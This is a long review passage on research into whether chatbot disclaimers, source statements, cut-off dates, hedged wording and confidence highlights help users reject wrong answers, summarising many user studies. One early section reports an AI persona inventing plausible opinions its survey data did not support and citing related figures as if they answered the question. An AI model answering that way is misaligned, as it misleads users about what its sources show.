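A user can know where a chatbot's information comes from without knowing what is missing from it. In *You Always Get an Answer*, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with AI-generated personas, fictional characters that represent groups of real people. Designers and marketers can question a persona to learn what a group of customers thinks. The study's two personas, Linda and Mark, drew on a survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes toward AI.

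Fifty-four people, most of them researchers or engineers, chatted with one of the personas to answer seven questions. One question was how the persona felt about using generative AI to write for social media. The survey had no data on this, so the right choice was "No answer." The other options were that the persona favored it, opposed it, was not sure or refused to reply.

The system handled the question inconsistently. It showed 39 users a notice that the survey had no data on the subject, and 33 of them chose the right option. Of the 15 who received no such notice, 11 chose a wrong one. The system also invented a plausible reply for 28 users, and 16 of them answered incorrectly.

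These groups overlap, because 14 of the 28 invented replies also contained the notice. Combining the published counts gives a clearer picture:

| What the system's reply contained | Users | Users who correctly chose "No answer" |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that there was no data, and no invented reply | 25 | 24 (96%) |
| A notice that there was no data, and an invented reply | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| An invented reply without a notice | 14 | 3 (21%) |

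The one remaining user received neither and answered correctly. The notice seems to have worked very well alone, but less well when the system then gave an opinion anyway. Some users complained that these mixed replies were too long, and one said the sentence and a half about the missing data should have been the whole answer.

The invented replies often contained survey results on a related subject. For example, one reply included the finding that 72% of the persona's group wanted social media companies to make accurate decisions about false information, even if this took longer. That does not show how the group feels about AI-written posts. A chatbot can therefore use its stated source and still mislead the user by answering a different question.

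Unlike the experiments on ChatAI and the AI nurse, this study recorded whether people accepted an unsupported answer. But Kaate and colleagues did not assign the notices at random. The system gave different users different replies, so users' phrasing of their questions may have affected both the reply and their final choice. The groups were also small, and the "No answer" option may have reminded users that the data could be incomplete.

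All 54 users had also read at the start that the personas came from a survey of 10,260 people in the United States. Most of those who saw no later notice still chose a wrong option. The study cannot show whether the opening statement helped a little, because everyone read it. Kaate and colleagues recommend an opening message about the limits of the data, but they did not test one. The notice that went with better answers appeared in response to a particular question that the data did not cover.

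### Knowledge cut-off dates

A language model learns from text collected up to a certain date, its knowledge cut-off, and may have no information about later events. Stating this date could help users more than a general description of the data, because it gives them a reason to doubt answers about later events in particular.

In an online survey of 220 people by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, outdated information and oversimplification were the two most common kinds of misleading content that people reported encountering from ChatGPT. But there appears to be no published experiment on whether stating a cut-off date makes users more likely to reject outdated answers or check them.

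The benefit might be limited because users often do not know which facts have changed. A resident may have no reason to connect the parking chatbot's March date with her question. The date can also be misleading. *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use language models to deal with disinformation, notes that official cut-off dates often differ greatly from effective ones. The model in that study had learned partly from text generated by an older model, and its effective cut-off could have been anywhere from September 2021 to January 2024. Participants lost trust in it when they noticed outdated answers. A cut-off date is also harder to interpret when a chatbot searches the web, since some of its answers are newer than the cut-off and others are not.

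A useful experiment would ask about facts from before and after the stated date, with right and wrong answers for each period. If stating the date helped, people would reject more outdated answers without also rejecting correct answers about things that had not changed.

### Source statements as credentials

A statement that a chatbot uses official documents describes the quality of its input. Like a doctor's medical degree, it is a reason to expect good answers in general, but it does not show that a particular answer is right. For that, the documents also have to cover the question and be up to date, and the chatbot has to find the relevant passage, report it accurately and apply it to the user's situation. The parking chatbot could read the correct price list and still give a resident the fee for the wrong zone.

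Such statements can still be useful, because users should trust a chatbot more overall if good documents make it more accurate. But a statement that makes users more accepting of every answer has the opposite effect to the general warning in the earlier example. That warning lowered the user's score from 78 to 66. The statement would raise the score back to 78, but the user would also accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 14.

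*Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information* (2023) describes Jennifer, a health chatbot that expert volunteers built. People either wrote and selected its answers by hand or prepared the templates that generated them, so the experts' involvement was evidence about the answers as well as the sources. Users trusted Jennifer's answers when they came with links to a credible source, but the paper warns that this trust could lead people to rely on the chatbot inappropriately and make them less able to recognize misinformation when an answer is flawed.

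The same concern applies to adding signs of human expert oversight to AI-generated information, which the ChatAI researchers suggested after finding that people trusted a scientist more than a chatbot. Such signs would probably raise trust, but the added trust would be justified only if the experts checked the answers or otherwise made them more accurate.

Evidence about performance can override a credential, as it did for cognitive trust in Chen and Sundar's classifier. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a similar pattern for labels on individual answers. Source labels received some of the highest trust ratings, but the effects of the labels largely disappeared once participants learned which answers were correct. In ordinary use, however, people often never learn whether an answer was right. A resident who is fined for paying last year's fee may not connect the fine with the chatbot,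 and someone who follows mediocre health advice may never find out that it was mediocre.

Researchers should test how users respond to claims that a chatbot uses only official documents, such as GOV.UK Chat's statement that it relies on government guidance. No published experiment seems to have compared the same chatbot with and without such a claim and measured how often people accept its right and wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers should misreport an official document, and others should quote one correctly but apply it to the wrong case. Users who check whether the quoted text is genuine could catch the first kind of error and still miss the second.

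## Warning users that the chatbot can make mistakes

OpenAI has shown ChatGPT's users the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." A general warning like this is easy for an organization to add, because the same words apply to every answer. Researchers have found little evidence in experiments that it makes users more cautious, but they have rarely measured whether it leads users to check the answers.

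### Decisions with and without the warning

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning in a randomized trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three clinical cases and chose between two diagnoses. Every case was deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both. Students then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that explained why the other diagnosis was correct. After reading it, they could switch diagnoses. Some students, chosen at random, saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback.

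Students changed their diagnosis slightly more often with the warning (15.9% of the time) than without it (15.3%), which is the opposite of what a warning should achieve. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.09, p = 0.84).

However, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting switching rate of 15.3%, that corresponds to rates of roughly 8% to 32%. The trial found no sign of an effect, but it cannot rule out that the warning halved or doubled the rate of switching, so it does not show that warnings fail.

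Kıyak and colleagues explain the result as a floor effect. The average weight of advice was 0.15, half the 0.30 average in earlier research on advice-taking. In their view, students already gave ChatGPT's advice so little weight that a warning could hardly reduce it further.

Low credence is a plausible reason for the low figure, but there are other possible reasons. With only two diagnoses to choose from, a student either switches to the advice or doesn't move at all, so a weight of 0.15 is essentially the switching rate. It is not fully comparable with results from numerical estimates, where people can move part of the way. The students had also just committed themselves to an answer, and an ambiguous case gave them little reason to abandon it. If they already followed the advice too rarely for a warning to make much difference, the same warning might have more effect on people who usually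 follow a chatbot, such as the puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

Another limitation is that in the ambiguous cases, neither diagnosis was clearly wrong. The trial therefore measured students' willingness to take ChatGPT's advice, but not whether they over-relied on it or caught its errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that did include wrong advice, although it did not test a warning. Forty-four physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. About 70% did so. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant mistakes. The group with the flawed suggestions scored lower on diagnostic reasoning. All of the physicians had completed a 20-hour program on AI literacy, so even people who have learned a good deal about AI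 can be vulnerable to its errors. (Because everyone had taken the program, the trial does not show whether it helped.)

In Kıyak and colleagues' study, the warning may have affected how students thought. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those given the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of those not given it. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The caution in the database tutor's replies was likewise associated with longer messages from students, but its effect on their marks was uncertain.

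### Warnings and ratings of trust

*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* (Metzger, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared how a warning and a chatbot's style affect trust. Among 594 participants, being told beforehand about possible inaccuracies did not change trust, while an authoritative style raised it. Users might therefore trust a confident-sounding chatbot with a warning more than a less authoritative one without a warning. These results do not show whether users also relied on the chatbot more.

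*Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) includes three experiments that Henestrosa ran with Joachim Kimmerle. Participants read a short introduction to text-generating AI, then a science article that they believed an AI had written, alone or with a human. Depending on the experiment, the introduction described the technology's limitations, its strengths, both or neither. These introductions were more informative than ChatGPT's one-line warning. Participants then rated the credibility of the article and of its author.

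| Date | Participants | Subject of the article | Effect on the article's credibility | Effect on the author's credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 341 German speakers | Climate change | No significant difference between strengths and limitations | No clear difference between strengths and limitations |
| July 2022 | 409 Americans | Fat-shaming | No clear difference | Lower after limitations than after a basic introduction (5.51 against 6.32), but only when AI was the sole author |
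| August 2024 | 512 German speakers | Social media and mental health | No significant difference | Higher after limitations, and also after strengths |

*Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle) concludes that disclaimers alone do not affect how people perceive AI output. This fits how people rated the articles, but ratings of the author did change, in opposite directions in 2022 and 2024.

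In the 2021 experiment, writing style influenced people much more than information about the system's limits did. Each participant read one article in a neutral tone and another with the same facts but emotional words such as "catastrophic" and "terrifying." Participants rated the neutral article's credibility 0.95 points higher on a 7-point scale. Writing style also had more influence than information about the system's limits in the experiment by Metzger and colleagues.

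As in the ChatAI experiment, the texts contained no planted errors, so lower ratings might only have meant that people doubted accurate information. Participants read finished articles instead of questioning a chatbot, and they did not have to act on what they read. The first two experiments took place before ChatGPT's release, when few people had used anything like it.

### Less trust in AI, but the same belief in the article

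People can become less trusting of AI in general and still believe something an AI wrote. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) measured trust and belief separately in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, 603 American adults read an article, did a word puzzle for a minute and then answered two questionnaires on a scale from 0 to 10. One had eight items about trust in AI, such as "I trust AI-generated content." The other had seven statements about trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone.

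The researchers used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favor of the theory, then edited it. Most participants read this article, while a control group read about a retiring radio host. Those who read the one-sided article agreed more with the economic statements than the control group did, and the difference shows how much the article influenced them. Spearing and colleagues call the agreement score "misinformation reliance," but it measures only how much people believed the statements, not how they used the information.

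The researchers then compared groups of people who all read the article credited to ChatGPT. Some saw ChatGPT's standard warning after the article. Others first read a 174-word passage explaining that AI systems can reproduce human biases and make false claims. A comparison group saw neither.

The passage lowered general trust in AI but accounted for only about 1.6% of the variation in trust scores. The standard warning did not significantly lower trust. Neither message significantly changed agreement with the economic statements, so even the people who came to trust AI less were no less influenced by its article.

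A non-significant result may only mean that an experiment was too small. Spearing and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For both messages, the data were nearly six times as likely if the message had no effect on agreement as if it had one, which is moderate evidence that the messages did not work. For the standard warning's effect on trust, the ratio was only 1.57, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the warning lowered trust slightly.

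The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article that contained invented experts and statistics. The passage about AI was longer, at 301 words, and explained that AI tools can invent such evidence. It again lowered general trust. Agreement with the economic statements did not fall significantly (p = 0.071), but the Bayes factor was only 1.40. The evidence that the passage lowers trust without changing beliefs is therefore weaker than in the first experiment, and the longer passage may have slightly reduced the article's influence.

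Some participants instead read a 77-word correction after the article. It said that fact-checking had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarized criticisms of the theory. The correction significantly reduced agreement with the economic statements. But the correction group did not differ significantly from the group that had read the passage about AI, so the experiment does not establish that corrections work better than such passages. Only the group that read both the passage and the correction did not differ significantly from the control group.

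A chatbot's operator could not easily copy this approach, because someone has to find the errors before writing a correction, and a chatbot generates its answers on the spot.

### A disclaimer that mentioned a doctor

The most encouraging result comes from an older study of voice assistants. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) asked 32 people to read four questions about medication aloud to simulated assistants. A researcher controlled the assistants, which gave prepared advice, all of which clinicians had judged potentially harmful in the circumstances. For example, one assistant recommended common painkillers for a person with asthma who was taking a blood thinner.

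After half of the replies, the assistant added that its information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor." Participants then described what they would do. Across 128 replies, their plans were as follows:

- Follow the harmful advice: 54 times (42%).
- Look for more information: 43 times (34%).
- Contact a doctor or other health professional: 23 times (18%).
- Do nothing: 8 times (6%).

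People planned to contact a professional after 30% of the replies with a one-sentence disclaimer (19 plans), compared with 6% of the replies without one (4 plans).

Unlike ChatGPT's warning, the sentence pointed to someone who could give better advice, and people heard it immediately after asking about a drug, when the risk was easy to see. Both differences may have helped, and the parking chatbot's warning, "I can make mistakes", has neither of these features.

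However, Bickmore and colleagues measured intentions. Participants answered just after the assistant had mentioned a doctor, so some may have repeated the suggestion because it was fresh in their minds or seemed to be the responsible answer. They did not have the medical problems in question, and they could say they would call a doctor without spending the time or money to do it. Participants rated their likelihood of following through higher after a disclaimer (6.64 against 6.38 out of 7), but this was also a stated intention.

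It is also unclear whether the disclaimer kept anyone from following harmful advice. The researchers reported a significant effect of the disclaimer on only one of the four plans, contacting a professional. Without the disclaimer, some people who chose that plan might have looked for more information rather than followed the advice. Because all the advice was harmful, the study could not show how often a disclaimer would make people delay acting on good advice.

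### Why general warnings might fail

Blanchard and colleagues reasonably conclude that general warnings have weak and mixed effects, but they have little evidence for this. Their table includes only three experiments with a general warning or disclaimer: one by Kıyak and colleagues, one by Spearing and colleagues, and one in which a persistent disclaimer reduced over-reliance on one task. An older experiment by Kreps and colleagues, which Spearing and colleagues cite, also had inconsistent results. A disclaimer on news stories made Democrats doubt only the stories that suited their politics, while Republicans doubted only the stories that didn't suit theirs.

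The experiments may also have missed a benefit. ChatGPT displays a warning to check important information, but neither Kıyak and colleagues nor Spearing and colleagues measured whether participants checked anything. If a warning had led a few people to look up an answer later, it would still have appeared useless in both experiments.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the weak results, and the evidence for them varies.

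#### People do not notice the warning

Experiments provide direct evidence that people pay little attention to disclaimers. In their 2024 experiment, Henestrosa and Kimmerle showed participants four statements right after the introduction to AI and asked which two had appeared in it. Of the 665 people who had passed the other checks, 154 failed this one. More than half of the participants in the ChatAI experiment failed a similar question. People using a chatbot to get something done probably pay even less attention than paid participants.

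Inattention cannot be the whole explanation, though, so larger print would not solve the problem. Henestrosa and Kimmerle analyzed only people who passed the check, and the introductions still had no significant effect on the article's credibility. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, at least some readers must have noticed the passage about AI, since it lowered their trust, but it did not clearly reduce the article's influence.

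#### People already know that chatbots make mistakes

A warning can have little effect if users already know that the chatbot makes mistakes. Respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) were largely aware that AI can be wrong, and rated phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" poorly. One participant in Bickmore and colleagues' study said that the disclaimer was "stating the obvious." Kıyak and colleagues propose a floor effect, which is a version of this explanation.

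Still, none of these experiments compared people who knew about AI errors with people who did not. In Henestrosa and Kimmerle's 2024 experiment, nearly half of the participants said they knew little or nothing about AI, and describing AI's limitations did not make participants as a whole find the article less credible. This suggests that prior knowledge is not the only obstacle.

Respondents in the 2026 survey preferred wording that encourages action, such as "double-check for accuracy," but popular wording may not change behavior. ChatGPT's warning already includes "Check important info," and that wording made no measurable difference to medical students' diagnoses or to people's beliefs about economics.

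#### Repetition makes people ignore it

People may stop noticing a message that they see every day. Some of Bickmore and colleagues' participants predicted that they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it in every conversation. The researchers also cite studies in which people paid less attention to warnings on consumer products they knew well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson hypothesize that disclaimers may work best for new users and in short interactions.

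Repetition does not explain why the warning had no measurable effect in these studies. Participants in Spearing and colleagues' experiment saw it only once, and the medical students saw it with no more than three cases. Repetition could weaken the warning further, but researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks or months to find out.

#### People read it as a sign of honesty

Disclosing a chatbot's limits might make it seem more trustworthy. Todkar (2026) proposes this in *The Transparency Trap* after an exploratory survey in which 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short texts on finance, medicine and AI. One respondent wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information.

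The survey supports the honesty reading only as a hypothesis, because the evidence comes from open-ended comments and Todkar did not measure whether people noticed the disclaimers or acted on the information. The disclaimer on the AI texts described them as "general information about AI systems," so readers may not have taken it as a chatbot's admission about its own answers.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Todkar asked people how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Those who had seen no disclaimer gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, and those who had seen a banner at the top of the text gave 3.26. People were apparently rating something other than the disclaimer's effect, so the lack of a significant difference between placements is weak evidence that placement does not matter.

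Henestrosa and Kimmerle's 2024 experiment provides somewhat better evidence, because it assigned the introductions at random. When AI was the sole author, its credibility averaged 5.66 out of 7 among people who had read about its limitations, 5.54 among those who had read about its strengths, and 5.25 among those who had read no introduction. People may therefore respond well to any explanation of how a system works, whether or not it admits weaknesses. In the 2022 experiment, describing the AI's limitations made it seem less credible, which also counts against the idea that honesty about limitations raises credibility.

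Bickmore and colleagues' interviews suggest that people react differently to disclaimers. One participant liked the disclaimer because "real companies always have a disclaimer." Another found the advice more credible without it, and a third thought the company was only protecting itself.

#### The warning does not indicate which answer is wrong

A user who takes a general warning seriously still has to decide what to check. Checking everything would remove much of the reason for using a chatbot, and a wrong answer often looks like a right one. Spearing and colleagues suspect that their participants became more skeptical of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in the article.

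This explanation fits the results well, but the direct evidence is limited. None of the experiments above compared a general warning with one that identified the risky part of an answer. The closest comparison comes from Spearing and colleagues, whose passage about AI and correction of the article did not differ significantly in their effects.

Bickmore and colleagues found that people were less likely to plan to follow harmful advice when they had a reason to doubt that particular answer. Before giving advice, each assistant repeated the question, either accurately or in a garbled form based on real speech-recognition errors. Participants planned to follow the harmful advice after 33 of the 64 accurate versions and 21 of the 64 garbled ones. An accurate version showed only that the assistant had heard the question correctly, but some participants took it as a reason to trust the advice.

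## Cautions and confidence signals attached to each answer

The parking chatbot could print "Check this answer" under every reply (a persistent disclaimer) or only under the replies most likely to be wrong (a confidence signal). Only the confidence signal would help a resident decide which answers to check.

A confidence signal helps only if it tracks accuracy. Suppose again that a chatbot answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and that it marks 20 answers as doubtful. If 16 of the marked answers are wrong, a user who reverses the marked answers and accepts the rest gets 92 questions right. If the chatbot marks 20 answers at random, only about 4 of them will be wrong, and the same user gets about 68 right, fewer than the 80 she would get by accepting every answer. If she checked the marked answers instead of reversing them, she would avoid this loss, but she would find about 4 errors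 instead of 16 for the same effort.

In several of the experiments below, researchers attached signals to both right and wrong answers. These experiments show how people react to a signal, but not how much an accurate signal would help.

### A disclaimer on logic questions and jars of beans

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson compared a persistent disclaimer with two other ways of making people think about a chatbot's advice. They recruited 400 Americans online and analyzed data from 397. Each participant answered two logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars.

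Participants answered each question alone, saw advice the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o, and then answered again. Half the advice on the LSAT questions was right, and the advice on the jars ranged from much too low to much too high. Participants could earn a small bonus for accuracy, and the researchers asked them not to consult outside sources.

Four groups of about 100 people saw the advice in different forms:

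- Control: a direct recommendation with an explanation.
- Disclaimer: the same advice, followed by a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the chatbot might not know the full context.
- Highlighting: the same advice, with words in red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%.
- No direct answer: an argument or calculation from which participants had to work out the recommendation themselves.

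Bo, Wan and Anderson, like Schemmer and colleagues, left out cases where the advice matched the participant's first answer, but they also counted a switch from one wrong LSAT answer to another as over-reliance.

| Condition (LSAT questions) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Gap between following right and wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
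| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| No direct answer | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

Highlighting and withholding the direct answer both reduced over-reliance significantly, but largely by making people follow less advice of any kind. With highlighting, people followed 18 points less of the wrong advice and 14 points less of the right advice. (The increases in under-reliance were not statistically significant.)

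Only the disclaimer improved both figures. The researchers summarized appropriate reliance by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio was 1.17 in the control group and 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04). The other two conditions also had higher ratios than the control group, but those differences could have been due to chance.

This is the best experimental result for a fixed message, but it is fragile. It rests on two LSAT questions, and it was the only one of 12 comparisons of this ratio, across both tasks, to reach statistical significance. Taken separately, the drop in over-reliance was borderline (p = 0.05) and the drop in under-reliance was not significant (p = 0.2).

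The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final scores. Across all conditions, participants got 36.0% of the LSAT questions right on their own and 46.1% right after seeing the advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice, they would have reached 62.1%.

### The same disclaimer on the jars

For the estimation task, the researchers defined reliance in three ways, based on the weight of advice. Each cell in the table gives over-reliance first and under-reliance second.

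| Condition (jars) | Any movement toward the advice | More than halfway | Almost all the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 85% / 9% | 61% / 20% | 32% / 53% |
| Disclaimer | 78% / 9% | 53% / 26% | 21% / 61% |
| Highlighting | 77% / 7% | 58% / 20% | 23% / 70% |
| No direct answer | 57% / 33% | 45% / 55% | 33% / 66% |

No condition significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong reliance, however reliance was defined. The disclaimer made people less likely to adopt bad advice almost in full (21% against 32%), but they also seemed less likely to adopt good advice. Withholding the direct answer had the largest effect, cutting over-reliance from 85% to 57% when any movement toward the advice counted as reliance, and raising under-reliance from 9% to 33%. Some participants apparently thought doing the last step of the calculation themselves was not worth the effort.

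In the table, over-reliance in the control group was either 85% or 32%, depending on how far people had to move toward the advice before the researchers counted them as relying on it.

### Confidence after the advice

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5 before and after seeing the advice. On the LSAT questions, across all conditions, their confidence rose more when they had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one (p = 0.02). Ideally, it would rise less after a wrong choice.

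The four conditions differed somewhat:

- In the control group, changes in confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong choices on either task.
- With the disclaimer, people who followed LSAT advice gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.04).
- With highlighting, people gained more confidence on the LSAT after wrong choices than after right ones (p = 0.03).
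- Without a direct answer, people gained more confidence after right choices, but only on the jars.

Highlighting was also the only intervention that lowered all three final ratings, which covered the accuracy of the advice, its helpfulness and how confident it made people feel. People who used chatbots more often in daily life gave higher ratings but did not follow the advice more often. As in earlier experiments, people's opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they followed it.

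### Why the disclaimer may have helped on only one task

Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest the difference had to do with effort. The LSAT advice was short, so one extra sentence may have added enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. The advice on the jars was longer and full of calculations. Some participants may have skipped to the final number, while others ignored the advice altogether.

Another possible explanation is that people could act on the disclaimer in only one of the tasks. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so someone who reads "verify this information" can reread the passage and check the argument. They can't count the chickpeas in a photograph when most are hidden behind others. If this is right, the parking chatbot's disclaimer should work better when the price list is one click away.

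The timing data do not clearly support either explanation. Relative to the time spent on their first answer, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people in the control group, so there is no sign that they reread the passage at length. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, because the LSAT result is fragile. An experiment with many more questions, only some of which people could check for themselves, would help show which explanation is right.

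The design may also understate over-reliance in ordinary use, because having to answer first already makes people think.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in the wording of an answer. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people interpret statements without hedges as confident, so a chatbot that never hedges may lead users to overestimate its reliability.

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge in September 2023, when AI search was still new. The researchers asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional "AI system A," adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the internet as they normally would.

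In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems..." In another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems..." A third group saw no hedges, and a fourth answered without AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in the AI's answers (of 5) | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
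| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (same answer by chance) | n/a | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly affected all three measures, while impersonal hedges did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that the choice of perspective matters, but the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly from each other on any of these measures. They differed only in people's willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. An organization that wants people to keep using its chatbot might therefore prefer the impersonal wording, although this experiment offers less evidence that it prevents mistakes.

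The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. We would therefore expect hedges to make people reject right and wrong answers alike, and to some extent they did. In the first-person group, over-reliance fell from 56% for unhedged answers to 48% for hedged ones, while under-reliance rose from 8% to 11%. In the impersonal group, over-reliance fell from 67% to 52% and under-reliance rose from 5% to 17%. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis.

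Over-reliance fell by more than under-reliance rose, even though the hedges contained no information about accuracy. This may be because people checked hedged answers more often. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching gives people a chance to correct a wrong answer, and they will often still keep a right one. Participants without AI did best overall, but this comparison depends heavily on the AI being wrong half the time.

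People also interpreted the hedges in different ways. Of the 186 participants who saw them, 102 thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem human. People with these interpretations have less reason to check an answer.

### The gap between model confidence and user confidence

A chatbot needs some measure of its uncertainty to decide when to hedge. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and researchers can use the probability of the chosen answer as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text.

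Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users lose in this way. In their experiments, 301 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong.

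Participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between user confidence and model confidence the calibration gap. They also measured a discrimination gap, the difference between how well the models' confidence and participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

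In a second set of experiments, the models' answers began with "I am not sure," "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Participants' confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although people who read long explanations were no better at recognizing right answers than people who read none.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps shrank. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes the wording as linked to the model's confidence, but participants saw all three wordings at every level of model confidence, so a "not sure" was often misleading. People who used a consistently honest chatbot might learn to rely on its wording more.

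Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model better, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. The questions were difficult, and learning that option C is doubtful does not help someone who cannot choose between A, B and D. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

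*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not improve their decisions, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

### Highlighting doubtful figures in product search

Participants had a practical way to check answers in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025). For the 2023 experiment, which used GPT-3, the researchers recruited 120 people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. In each of three tasks, participants compared two SUVs and had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They could ask an AI search tool during the tasks.

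One group saw plain text. A second group saw measurements in red if GPT-3 had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the remaining measurements in green.

The tool gave mostly correct measurements on the first two tasks, and all three groups did well. On the third task, its first reply was often wrong. Only 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. Highlighting did not significantly change how people rated the tool's reliability, so measuring only trust would have missed most of the benefit.

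The improvement came largely from follow-up questions. Among people who first asked the tool for the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the third task, up from 5 of 24 on the second. With plain text, only 2 of 19 did so on either task. Highlighting therefore led people to check more when the answer was wrong, which a fixed disclaimer can do only by chance.

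However, the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for everything except the first question of the third task, so low confidence coincided with errors and people could usually get the right figure by asking again. A real chatbot may give a resident who asks twice about a parking fee the same wrong figure both times. Even under these favorable conditions, more than 40% of people with highlighting chose the wrong vehicle on the third task.

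Spatharioti and colleagues highlighted only measurements, which participants needed for their decision and could look up, whereas Bo, Wan and Anderson highlighted any improbable word in an argument in the LSAT experiment. The difference matters because a model may give a word a low probability only because several other words would fit equally well. In a sentence about a fee, the parking chatbot might give "costs" a low probability because "is" would also fit, even if it gives the amount of the fee a high probability.

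*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) provides newer evidence of this problem from a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions. Showing uncertainty for individual tokens (words or parts of words) made people agree with the AI more often, apparently without making them better at detecting errors. Showing uncertainty for relations within an answer reduced the checking that it should encourage. People clicked fewer links and searched the web less, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information.

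### How well confidence tracks accuracy

A chatbot's confidence scores can reflect accuracy in two ways. They can rank answers well, with higher scores for right answers than for wrong ones. They can also be calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. A chatbot that reports 95% confidence for answers that are right 80% of the time, and 85% for answers that are right half the time, ranks its answers well but overstates its accuracy. A designer could still use its scores to decide which answers to mark as doubtful, but users who saw the percentages would trust the answers too much.

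In the tests by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' confidence scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than users' judgments did. But in about a quarter of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher score. A warning based on these scores would miss some errors, and users might take the absence of a warning as a reason not to check.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are still more confident than accurate on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks, where users most need a warning, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates. A confidence signal that works on easy test questions may not work on the difficult questions an organization's users ask.

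### Comparing labels, percentages and sources

The largest comparison of signals is *When Should I Trust This?*, an October 2026 study by Warren, Eser and colleagues. They showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about gardening, physics or medicine, either correctly or incorrectly. The incorrect gardening answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

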